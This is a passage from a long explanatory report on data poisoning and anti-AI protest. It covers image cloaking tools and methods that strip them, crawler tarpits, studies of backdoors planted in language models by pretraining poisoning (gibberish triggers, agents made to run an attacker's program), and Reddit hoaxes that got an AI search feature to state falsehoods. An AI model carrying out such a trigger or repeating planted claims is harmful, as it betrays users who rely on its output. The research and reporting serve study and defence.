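Unlike Glaze, Nightshade must be able to make a model worse for other people, or it wouldn't impose a cost on developers. Its makers can fairly say they would rather have licences than broken models, but the threat works only if developers believe their models might break.

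People downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in five days, Zhao told InformationWeek's *A Lesson in Nightshade and Defenses Against GenAI Content Abuses*. Van Deun uses it for her own work and expects it to have more impact than Glaze. By the last section's reasoning about recruitment, Nightshade should have struggled to find users, because artists who don't use it still get nearly all of any benefit. Perhaps the chance to fight back was enough of a reward, or many users thought it would protect their own pictures.

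### What the downloads show

Glaze had 740,000 downloads by June 2023. By March 2025, according to Chicago magazine, it had passed 5 million and Nightshade 2 million. *Light in the darkness* (Research in Germany, 2025) put the combined total at more than 8.8 million in June 2025. Interest had revived in March 2025, when OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT that could instantly produce pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Legal experts pointed out that copyright covers particular works, not styles, which helps explain why artists look for technical protection. Glaze would probably not have helped the studio, though, because base models could already imitate its style.

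Downloads are only a rough measure of how many people were interested. Someone who installs three versions of Glaze may count three times, while an artist who uses the team's web version on a phone may not count at all. Downloads also don't show how many pictures people have altered, and Glaze's makers can't count those because the software sends them no art or data. Slow processing probably limits the number. According to the Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, a 20-minute job can take five hours on a computer that is busy with other programs.

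To affect a commercial model, enough altered pictures targeting the same word also have to get through crawling and filtering. Suppose each of Nightshade's 2 million downloads led to one published picture, and 1% of those pictures showed dragons. That would be 20,000 poisoned dragon pictures, equal to about 3% of the dragon-related pictures in LAION-Aesthetic and enough to pass the 2% mark. If a company collected only a tenth of them, the share would fall to 0.3%, and the attack would probably fail. Nobody outside the companies knows which of these cases is more realistic.

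### Testing the protection

The first serious challenge to Glaze came in late 2023 from IMPRESS, a program meant to remove the cloak from pictures. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested the IMPRESS code and found that it had a limited effect except on famous historical artists, whose styles the base model had already learned. They could reasonably say that Glaze still protected the living artists who needed it.

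That defence became harder to sustain after Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones whom the base model was unlikely to know well. They cloaked 18 pictures by each artist at the strongest setting, then acted as a forger who has only the cloaked versions. They tried four ways of getting round the cloak, mostly with ordinary image-processing tools, and also tried ignoring it.

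People recruited online then compared pairs of generated pictures, one from the forger's model, trained on the cloaked art, and the other from a model trained on the untouched originals. For each artist there were ten prompts and five judges per pair, which made 50 judgements on quality and 50 on style. The judges would choose the forger's picture half the time if the cloak had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

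When forgers used the best single method against each of the three tools, judges preferred the forgery from cloaked art in more than 40% of comparisons for the typical artist. The method worked as well against contemporary artists (43.5%) as against historical ones (42.2%), so the reply to IMPRESS no longer applied. A forger who tried all four methods and kept the best result each time did at least as well as one with the original art. That comparison slightly favors the forger, who gets four attempts against one, but a real forger could also try all four.

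Glaze also did poorly when the imitator made no attempt to counter it. Judges still preferred the picture from cloaked art 30% of the time, whereas the Glaze team's results implied 10% at most. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences in how the two teams set up the fine-tuning. Artists can't control an imitator's settings, so a cloak that depends on them is fragile.

The study has limits. Ten artists is a small sample, and protection varied widely among them. The judges weren't artists, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to help with a study that might discredit the tools. The main test used version 1.1.1 of Glaze, although version 2.0 did no better in a follow-up. The study didn't cover Nightshade.

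Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did cover it in *LightShed*. Their program, also called LightShed, learns to recognise the alterations from examples, which are easy to get because the artists' tools are free. It identified 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. It would miss about four of the 20,000 poisoned dragons in the earlier example. The filters that Nightshade's makers had tried missed around half. LightShed also removed the alterations, and it worked on Glaze and other tools too. Its makers share the code only on request and for research.

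LightShed's success casts doubt on the Glaze Project's argument, made on its website, that the cloak is like an extra dimension of the picture that differs from one artwork to the next and would therefore be hard for an attacker to find. *LightShed* found enough regularity for one program to recognise the changes made by several tools, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes Glaze's changes as structured patterns that recur across images.

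*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that attackers no longer needed a specialised program, because general-purpose image models could strip many kinds of protection. In a user study on pictures protected with Mist, these models did significantly better than LightShed. The tools that people use to imitate art can now undo the protection against imitation, and each new generation will probably be better at it.

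### Is weak protection better than none?

The Glaze team replied within days of Hönig and colleagues making their results public. It confirmed that their best method had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, and it released version 2.1, which resists the method better. It also argued that removing the cloak damages the art underneath, especially faces and heavily textured work, so the forger loses some of the style he wants to copy. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team added that this code produced better pictures than its own reconstruction of the method had. The attack remained strongest on smooth, clearly coloured art such as cartoons.

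The deeper disagreement is about whether updates can make up for the forger's advantage in timing. Once someone has downloaded a picture, the artist can't improve its cloak, while the forger can wait for a better method. Hönig and colleagues conclude that no update can fix this. Version 2.1 protects new pictures, but everything cloaked with earlier versions is as exposed as before. The Glaze team replied that attackers and defenders in security always have to keep adapting to each other, and that people are better off with antivirus programs and spam filters even though these sometimes fail. Artists can cloak their pictures again as new versions come out.

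The comparison with antivirus software is only partly convincing. An update to a virus scanner protects the whole computer from then on, but a new version of Glaze can't protect copies of an image that other people have already downloaded. Still, most imitators aren't very determined. Someone who wants a free portrait in an artist's style may give up when the first attempt looks wrong, and even a few months' protection can save the artist some commissions.

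Whether Glaze helps an artist depends mostly on what she would do without it. If she would post her pictures anyway, because clients find her through them, a weak cloak may help, and its only drawbacks are the time it takes and a slight loss of quality. If she would otherwise have kept them offline, trusting the cloak too much could leave her worse off. Hönig and colleagues worry about this second case, and say that the tools give "a false sense of security". In the Glaze survey, about half of those who posted online expected to post less, and false confidence could hurt these artists. The Glaze team says plainly that its tool isn't a permanent solution, but Hanna Foerster, who led the work on LightShed, thought it necessary to tell artists that they "are still at risk", according to the University of Cambridge.

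### Does Nightshade deter anyone?

Poisoning doesn't have to work every time to deter scraping. If a developer believes that a few scraped pictures in every thousand are poisoned, and can't tell which, the risk might be enough to make licensed pictures seem worth the price. Nightshade's makers also argued that even a company that found every poisoned picture would lose the benefit of scraping them, because it would have to leave them out of training, as the artists had asked. Poisoning would then give the company a selfish reason to respect an artist's choice to opt out.

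That argument was sound as long as developers could only detect poisoned pictures and discard them. LightShed weakens it, because developers who can clean a picture can train on it. They then only have to run one more program over the collection. This could still be a nuisance with billions of pictures, but developers already run several filters over every picture they collect.

The need for secrecy also weakens Nightshade as a deterrent. Its user guide advises artists not to announce that a picture is poisoned, since developers would filter it out, but poisoning can deter only developers who know about it. AdNauseam's users faced the same choice between clicking ads quietly and being noticed. Publicity about Nightshade partly solves the problem, because developers can know that poisoned pictures exist without knowing which ones they are. Before publishing the work, Nightshade's makers told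 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, about it. This made the threat credible but also gave the companies time to prepare.

The threat is also greater for some developers than others. A small company that updates a public model with 100,000 scraped pictures is doing almost exactly what the team tested, and Zhao's team thinks such companies are the least likely to respect an opt-out. A large developer has far more clean pictures of everything, and it can go back to an earlier version of its model if an update goes wrong. A developer that respects every opt-out could also suffer, because it might still pick up a poisoned picture of a dragon that a fan had reposted on another site.

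All this is reasoning about what developers might do. The Nightshade paper measures how poisoned pictures affect models, but it contains no evidence that any company changed how it collects pictures. Even if companies did change, they might not start licensing pictures.

There is also no public evidence that either tool has damaged a company's released base model. The Nightshade team poisoned its own copies of Stable Diffusion by adding pictures to the training data. The closest thing to a field test was in 2023, when Scenario, a commercial service, failed to imitate cloaked art. But the researchers chose and uploaded those pictures, and the failure affected only the custom models that Scenario trained on them.

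This lack of evidence doesn't prove that nothing has happened. If a commercial generator started drawing dragons badly, the cause might be poison, a badly chosen filter or a change to the model's design. To find out which, someone would need to retrain the same model without the poisoned pictures and compare the results, and only the developer has the data to do that.

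## Crawler traps and the 250-document finding, 2025

Artists had Glaze and Nightshade, but people who published text had little beyond robots.txt for turning crawlers away, and some crawlers ignored it. Many publishers used the file, and over 28% of the most important and actively maintained websites in C4, a public training dataset, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024, according to research cited in Zhang and colleagues' study of anti-AI protest on Reddit.

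Crawlers also cost money. In July 2024 Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, reported that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and run up more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) reported that AI crawlers made more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1% of all requests the company saw. Even that small share can cause harm because the requests arrive unevenly. A small site can go months without noticing a crawler and then get requests for its whole archive in one night.

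Blocking a crawler helps only until its operator notices and tries something else, a cycle that Cloudflare called "a never-ending arms race". The traps that became popular in 2025 avoid this problem by letting the crawler in.

### Answers that users couldn't take back

People who write on somebody else's website can't set traps there. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. Some users tried to delete their answers in protest. The site doesn't let users delete an answer the asker has accepted, so others replaced theirs with protest messages. One user said moderators restored his answers within an hour and suspended his account for seven days. The site's terms gave it a permanent licence to whatever users had posted.

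Deleting answers is a data strike, while defacing them is closer to poisoning, although a protest message is unlikely to teach a model to write bad code. Neither was likely to hurt OpenAI, because Stack Overflow keeps the earlier versions of edited posts and copies of its older answers were already all over the web. Programmers looking for help would have lost the most.

Someone who runs their own server has an advantage over these users because they can show readers one page and crawlers another.

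### Mazes without an exit

A pseudonymous programmer called Aaron released Nepenthes, named after a carnivorous pitcher plant, in mid-January 2025. When a crawler follows a link into the trap, the software generates a page full of links, each leading to another generated page. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* explains that none of the links leads out. Nepenthes also sends its pages slowly to keep the crawler waiting.

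The pages can contain text from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in some sample text. Given watercolour guides, it might write "let the green dry until the heron is wet enough to frame", which sounds right in short stretches but makes no sense as a whole.

Aaron wanted to waste crawlers' time and, if possible, harm the models trained on the babble, though he didn't promise it would work. "Be indigestible. Grow spikes," he said in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers that ignore robots.txt*. Ars Technica reported that he also warned site owners that Nepenthes was aggressive malware. Nobody knows how many of them installed it, partly because its users are discouraged from saying so. Heise online's *Nepenthes* presented the tool as an answer to crawlers that ignore site owners' wishes, but 404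 Media noted that people could also use it "offensively", as bait on a site with nothing to protect.

Iocaine, another tarpit released that January, serves more to keep crawlers away from a website's real content. It sits in front of the site and examines each request. Human visitors get the real site, while suspected crawlers get generated pages containing little more than strings of words, titles and links. These pages take little computing power to produce.

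Cloudflare announced AI Labyrinth in March 2025 and offered it to all customers, including those on the free plan. It adds hidden links to a customer's pages, but only when the visitor is a suspected scraper. The links lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance on a range of topics. A visitor who follows four links into this material is almost certainly a bot, and Cloudflare uses that information to recognise the same bot elsewhere.

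Cloudflare also said it didn't want AI Labyrinth to spread misinformation, so it filled the pages with scientific facts unrelated to the customer's site. A model trained on them would learn irrelevant but accurate science. AI Labyrinth therefore isn't training data poisoning, even though it looks much like Nepenthes to a crawler. Cloudflare still offered it in August 2026, according to its documentation.

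### What a maze costs, and who pays

Zhang and colleagues measured how long a maze can hold a crawler. They ran Iocaine on their own computer alongside a control site made of real web text, whose pages had the same size and number of links. Their crawler finished the control site after 395 requests. In Iocaine's maze, each request removed one address from the crawler's list of pages to visit and added an average of 4.37 new ones, so the list kept growing. When the researchers stopped the crawler at 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses remained on the list.

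A crawler in a maze therefore stops only when it reaches a limit of its own. This is a serious problem for a badly written crawler with no limit. But if each page takes up 20 kilobytes, a crawler that leaves any site after 1,500 pages downloads only 30 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. The experiment counted addresses, so it doesn't show how much money any AI company has lost.

A crawler trap can also burden the site that runs it. The guide *How to block and confuse AI crawlers with nepenthes and fail2ban* opens with a note that its author had to give up the experiment because the maze attracted so many bots that his small server was getting hundreds of requests a second. He had wanted fewer crawlers, but the endless supply of pages kept them on the site. Others deliberately attract crawlers. In the July 2026 talk *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) listed Nepenthes among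 the inspirations for an experiment in drawing bots to a site.

A maze could still do more harm than wasting bandwidth if its nonsense text got into a training set and a small amount were enough to spoil a model. Some of this text has reached public web archives, and in October 2025 a widely reported experiment appeared to show that a small amount was enough.

### When poison was a percentage

Researchers had usually described the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data for models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They tried four attacks, three of which used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model a false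 belief or a preference for one brand.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models into chatbots, and the poison lasted in every case except the harmful requests. The gibberish attack survived even when they poisoned only 0.001% of the data, and the models behaved normally when the trigger was absent. The researchers suggested that a publisher could put the trigger on its own pages so that a chatbot that looked them up couldn't give a sensible answer, a use that would appeal to many protesters.

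For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, a share of 0.1% means ten billion poisoned tokens. By that measure, large models looked safe from anyone without a vast supply of text. But the experiment couldn't test whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered, because all the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A share of 0.001% was a million tokens for every model, so the effect could have depended on either.

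### The 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, distinguished between the two explanations. The team, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

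Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

To measure this, the team gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of N tokens, it is:

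$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 30 means each token was, on average, as hard to guess as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably worse.

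With 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100, the attack didn't reliably work on any of them. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, which is a very different share of each training set:

| Model's parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 in 29,000 |
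| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 1 in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1 in 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 in 619,000 |

Poisoned documents' share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, while the effect stayed about the same. If anything, the smallest model was the least affected. Anthropic's charts show that the gibberish appeared only after a model had trained on roughly 100 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them. The runs with only 100 poisoned documents ended too early to show the effect.

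Clean text probably makes so little difference because it almost never contains the trigger, just as ordinary résumés almost never contained the freelancers' symbol. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. The team suspected that the effect depends on how many separate times the training program adjusts the model on poisoned text. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the trigger.

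The pattern held in two more tests. In one, the team took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the result.

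### From a training set to a real model

All of these models worked normally without the trigger, as the team intended, because people would soon notice a backdoor that made a model visibly worse. The result therefore applies to planting one response to one rare phrase, not to making a model worse in general.

The team also put the documents directly into the training data, bypassing the crawling and filtering that Graf and colleagues describe. If one planted page in fifty reached a training set, a protester would need 12,500 pages to get 250 through. The team's documents were also mostly gibberish, which filters are designed to remove.

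Anthropic argued that the finding gives attackers little, because their difficulty had always been getting any page into the training data, and an attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page longer. The second point may not hold, since the team's results suggest that the poison works better when it is spread across documents. But it's hard to see how knowing the number 250 helps an attacker who can't get pages into the data.

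The experiments were also limited in size. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The filtered English web text for Beam, the 2026 model described earlier, is 37 times that amount. Souly and colleagues said they didn't know whether the pattern would continue in larger models or hold for behaviour more complicated than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the second caution, noting that a model that produces gibberish when triggered is very different from one that secretly sends out a user's data.

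In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a rare trigger, the largest agent did so at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's file names, the figure was 92.7%.

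With a far smaller dose, 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens, and the rare trigger, the agent ran the program on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That dose had ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiment, but they were shorter, so the total amount of text was similar. A few thousand documents can therefore create a dangerous backdoor that works occasionally, but 250 would be a poor guide to how many it takes to make one reliable. In the main experiment, with 0.1% poison, the models did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tests.

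Poison without a trigger seems to fade more. Graf and colleagues found that their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of its planted preference for a company after fine-tuning, while models at least ten times larger kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend: larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor. The two teams planted different things in rather small models, so neither trend is a reliable guide to commercial chatbots.

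In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them still answered in English. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

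The extra clean data had made the poison stronger. Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that training only on Michael's lists doesn't establish whether the hidden habit belongs to Michael or to lists of numbers in general. The clean lists rule out the second possibility. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and nobody has shown the same effect in pretraining, but the result suggests that developers can't count on removing a backdoor by adding clean data.

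### How much junk it takes to break a model

Protesters who want a model to fail at everything have a much harder job. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text mixed with random tokens (*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*). When noise made up 20% of the data, the models' error at predicting clean text rose by only about 1%. The models trained with noise did slightly better than the clean one on text from Wikipedia and arXiv (a site for research papers).

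Noise can wreck a training run. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) looked for runs in which the model's error shot up and stayed up, in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. This never happened with clean data. When the most disruptive noise they found made up 5% of the tokens, a deep model of 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 5% would be 13 billion tokens, or about 7.7 million documents of the size they used. That is about 31,000 times the 250 documents in their finding. A developer whose run failed could also clean the data and start again.

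Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the milder harm in between. Some of their poison was the same kind as before, a trigger followed by gibberish, but they tested the models on clean text without the trigger. If ε is the poisoned share of the data, the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

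C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Doubling the clean data halves ε, so the general harm shrinks. If a were 1, going from 1% poison to 0.00016% would make that harm 6,250 times smaller. The backdoor in Souly's models, however, worked just as well when there was more clean data.

Halder and colleagues prove that in a simple, smooth theory of learning the exponent a should be 2. A well-trained model is at a minimum of error, so a small change in any direction raises the error very little. The exponents in their own runs weren't whole numbers, which they tentatively attribute to rare examples with an unusually large influence on training. They fitted the curve to larger shares than a backdoor needs, so extending it down to 250 documents is a guess.

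### "Regardless of model size"

Popular accounts of the finding dropped these distinctions within days, and the researchers' own summaries made them easy to miss. Davies and Gal (2025), two members of the team, wrote that 250 documents could produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume", which was true of the models they had tested. Anthropic used the phrase "LLMs of any size" in its headline but said in the post that the trend might not hold in larger models.

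PC Gamer repeated the phrase about model size but kept the word "backdoor". TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* mentioned the trigger, then said that this much corrupted data "can disrupt models regardless of their size", which sounds like general damage. The technical name for the gibberish attack, "denial of service", probably added to the confusion, since it usually means knocking a website offline. People on social media were already sharing the story as proof that language models were fundamentally flawed when the blogger behind Birchtree tried to correct it.

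The idea that "250 documents can ruin any model" was encouraging to people who already wanted to sabotage AI, because it meant that a few hundred volunteers could do what had seemed to need millions. Poison Fountain tells website owners that small quantities of poisoned data can significantly damage a language model. Zhang and colleagues found that 39.5% of threads in the Reddit community devoted to it contained claims that poisoning works, while 16.3% contained doubts.

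## Poison Fountain and the Reddit campaigns of 2026

Poison Fountain appeared about three months after the 250-document finding. Zhang and colleagues say it was released in December 2025, while the technology site Futurism says it launched in early January 2026. Both could be right if the service ran quietly for a few weeks before its makers asked website owners to join. The Register brought it wider attention on 11 January.

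In the same month somebody created r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd false news for AI to repeat. Anyone with a Reddit account can join, whereas Poison Fountain requires a website and some skill with servers. By the summer the forum had tens of thousands of followers and had fooled a search engine. Poison Fountain's effects, if any, are much harder to see.

### Flawed pages on request

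A website owner who joins Poison Fountain sets up their server to pass AI crawlers' requests to the service. The service generates a new page for each request, and the crawler receives that page instead of the real one. Human visitors still see the ordinary site. Nepenthes and Iocaine also feed generated pages to crawlers, but their pages make no sense as a whole. Poison Fountain's pages read like competent news, technical documentation or computer code with deliberate mistakes.

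Zhang and colleagues print two examples. One reads like an ordinary report of a baseball game in Kansas City interrupted by bad weather, but the visiting team is the Fort Worth Astros, which doesn't exist (the real Astros play in Houston). The other is code that should save a list if there is one and a blank if there isn't. It follows the rules of its programming language but does the reverse, so it throws the list away. The researchers found a defect in about two-thirds of the pages they checked.

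The mistakes vary from page to page, and the study describes no trigger that links them. The 250-document finding is therefore a poor guide to what Poison Fountain can do, because those documents all taught the same response to the same phrase. A model trained on 250 Poison Fountain pages would be exposed to unrelated mistakes, and correct pages elsewhere would contradict most of them. If the service harms a model at all, it would most likely degrade the model's general performance.

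Between February and June 2026, the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator. Each took effect on every participating site at once, without the owners doing anything. This is convenient, but the owners have to trust the developer with whatever their sites will give crawlers next. Other programmers have built on the service. Miasma, a tool released in March 2026, passes crawlers' requests on to it.

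### What the organisers want

The project's website says its makers agree with Geoffrey Hinton, the British computer scientist and prominent critic of AI, that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species". They therefore "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", though Hinton's view of the danger doesn't imply that he supports sabotage.

An anonymous member of Poison Fountain told The Register that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons", according to Futurism. But poisoned web pages can't affect models that people have already downloaded, and developers can still train new ones on archives that predate the poison. At most, Poison Fountain could make future models worse or more expensive than they would otherwise be.

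One supporter made this more modest case in *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. He argued that every period in which AI is worse gives people that much more time to take real action against it. That would be a reason to join even if the damage were temporary, but only if somebody used the time.

Another commenter took the project for copy protection, in which companies that pay for data get clean data and companies that steal it get poison. A third replied that the website doesn't read that way at all, and the organisers' statement supports him. Poison Fountain's makers object to the models themselves, whereas Nightshade's makers wanted developers to buy licences, a demand that a company could meet.

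### Are they insiders?

Much of the early interest came from the claim that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies. Futurism repeated the claim, citing only The Register's anonymous source, and named no person or employer. The source's warning that the situation was "escalating in a way the public is not generally aware of" is just as hard to check.

Outsiders have confirmed only that the service exists, that its output contains deliberate mistakes, and that somebody updates it often. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a single developer, who created a Reddit forum for it, r/PoisonFountain, in February 2026. The developer wrote about 156 of the forum's 291 posts with a known author (53.6%) and 22.9% of its 3,182 comments. This doesn't disprove the claim, since one account could be speaking for a group, but the public side of the campaign clearly relies on one person.

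The claim would matter most if employees had used inside knowledge, such as which filters their companies run. Based on published descriptions, the output doesn't seem to require such knowledge. A programmer who had read the public research on poisoning could probably have built the same service.

### The world's most trusted forum

The members of r/poisonai describe it as "the world's #1 source for Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information!" *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, in Tom's Guide, gives some typical headlines, including one saying that US food regulators have ruled that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. In the comments, members treat every story as true. Some have complained, still in character, that chatbots label one of their favourite stories "satirical misinformation", which suggests that at least some models can identify it as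 satire.

The forum had about 45,000 subscribers in late June. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) put the figure at 46,000 on 19 August. (The article calls the forum r/poison, but the Reddit spokesperson it quotes calls it r/poisonai.) Only about 1,000 people joined in the two months after the forum's best-known hoax made the news, so most subscribers came for other reasons. Subscribing takes one click, and many of the 46,000 may only read the jokes.

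### How a joke became a search result

The favourite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In June the members extended it to President Trump. AdNews quotes a post that few people could mistake for news. In it, Trump dies on 7 June 2026 after Vance, aged 205, bites him. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has told Trump that the bite will make him immortal, citing an article Kennedy wrote at 14, in red crayon, on a restaurant colouring sheet.

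A website called WKNA49 ran the story on 7 June as if it were true. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI, though Tom's Guide calls it an official news channel. WKNA49's version cited "sources familiar with the situation" and removed the clearest signs that the story was a joke, turning the crayon article into "literature Kennedy produced during his youth".

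The search engine DuckDuckGo has a feature called Search Assist that writes short answers with AI. On 25 June, reporters found an answer saying that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies.

A published screenshot shows that one user searched for "when did trump die of rabies". The wording would have favoured the hoax, because hardly any truthful page mentions both Trump and rabies. But AdNews reports that Search Assist gave the same answer to people who asked whether the president was dead, so the leading question was apparently unnecessary. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer, said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and promised updates.

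### Why training probably played no part

This was almost certainly answer-time poisoning, since Search Assist linked to the hoax as a source. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant pages, writes an answer from what it finds, and links to one or two of them.

The dates also suggest that the claim wasn't in a model's weights. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists the outside models that DuckDuckGo's AI tools use. One is OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and the version that Zhang and colleagues used in their research dates from 17 March. A model finished in March couldn't have learned about a death invented in June. Even a new model would have had only 18 days to learn from the article. DuckDuckGo also fixed the problem quickly, which would have been much harder if the claim had been in a model's weights.

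DuckDuckGo didn't explain how the trick worked in its short statement, so the conclusion rests on these clues. Some accounts give a different conclusion. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in its list of AI incidents, treats the case as evidence that AI systems are vulnerable to data poisoning. The entry's text is AI-generated and carries a note that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

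The size of the forum may not have mattered much either. The incident record lists no Reddit post among the answer's sources, only the WKNA49 article that apparently drew on one. In February, Schneier had pointed to the reporter who, working alone, fooled several chatbots with a single page about hot dogs. In June, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described research in which a short text, even in one comment, could get AI tools to produce spam fairly consistently.

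Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University in Australia, told AdNews that the poisoners were doing much the same thing as companies that try to get AI tools to mention their brands. He also thought AI developers would put up with some poisoned Reddit posts because the site is so useful for learning vocabulary and grammar. If so, r/poisonai's stories may reach training data. But a model would be trained on them alongside a huge amount of text in which Vance is alive, and might learn little from them except how people on r/poisonai write.

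### Why Reddit left the forum alone

A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company took no action against r/poisonai "because it is clearly satire". Reddit's policy prohibits AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, and the company generally doesn't consider satire misleading.

This is a reasonable account of how the posts look on Reddit, where a reader sees the crayon, the 205-year-old vice president and a page of similar stories. It fits less well with the forum's purpose, which is to get AI tools to repeat the stories to people who won't see any of that. Still, closing the forum in June wouldn't have corrected DuckDuckGo's answer, because the article it cited was on another website.

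### What AI's opponents talk about

Both campaigns are small parts of a large argument about AI on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts published between November 2022 and mid-June 2026 in 25 forums. Fifteen of the forums are anti-AI, four are pro-AI, two are for debate, and four are for general discussion. The sample includes r/PoisonFountain but not r/poisonai.

The researchers searched the posts for 46 known tools and kinds of action and found 23,913 candidates. They then used a language model to select the 3,312 that concerned a specific action against AI. The study calls these posts "actions", but a post qualified if it merely discussed a tool or asked how to use one, so the total counts conversations and could include a teacher asking about plagiarism software. More than half of the selected posts from the general forums were about detecting AI-written text, often in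 schoolwork.

About one in 6,200 of the posts collected, 151 in all, were about data poisoning. The artists' tools Glaze and Nightshade had 911 mentions together, and Poison Fountain had 64. Glaze and Nightshade were years older, but a gap that wide suggests that most people who want to interfere with training think first of protecting pictures.

Even in the forums that oppose AI, 58.8% of the 544 posts about image cloaking, data poisoning or tarpits only discussed the tools. 30.7% recommended using one, and 7.5% explained how to use one. Nearly all the instructions were for cloaking.

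To find out who had gone further, the researchers also read the threads, including the comments. Of 465 threads about nine tools, 108 announced a release and 57 contained a claim that someone had used a tool. Just over three-quarters of the claims came from forums that oppose AI. The claims are self-reported, and people who want to encourage others have a reason to exaggerate.

### How much their own side doubts them

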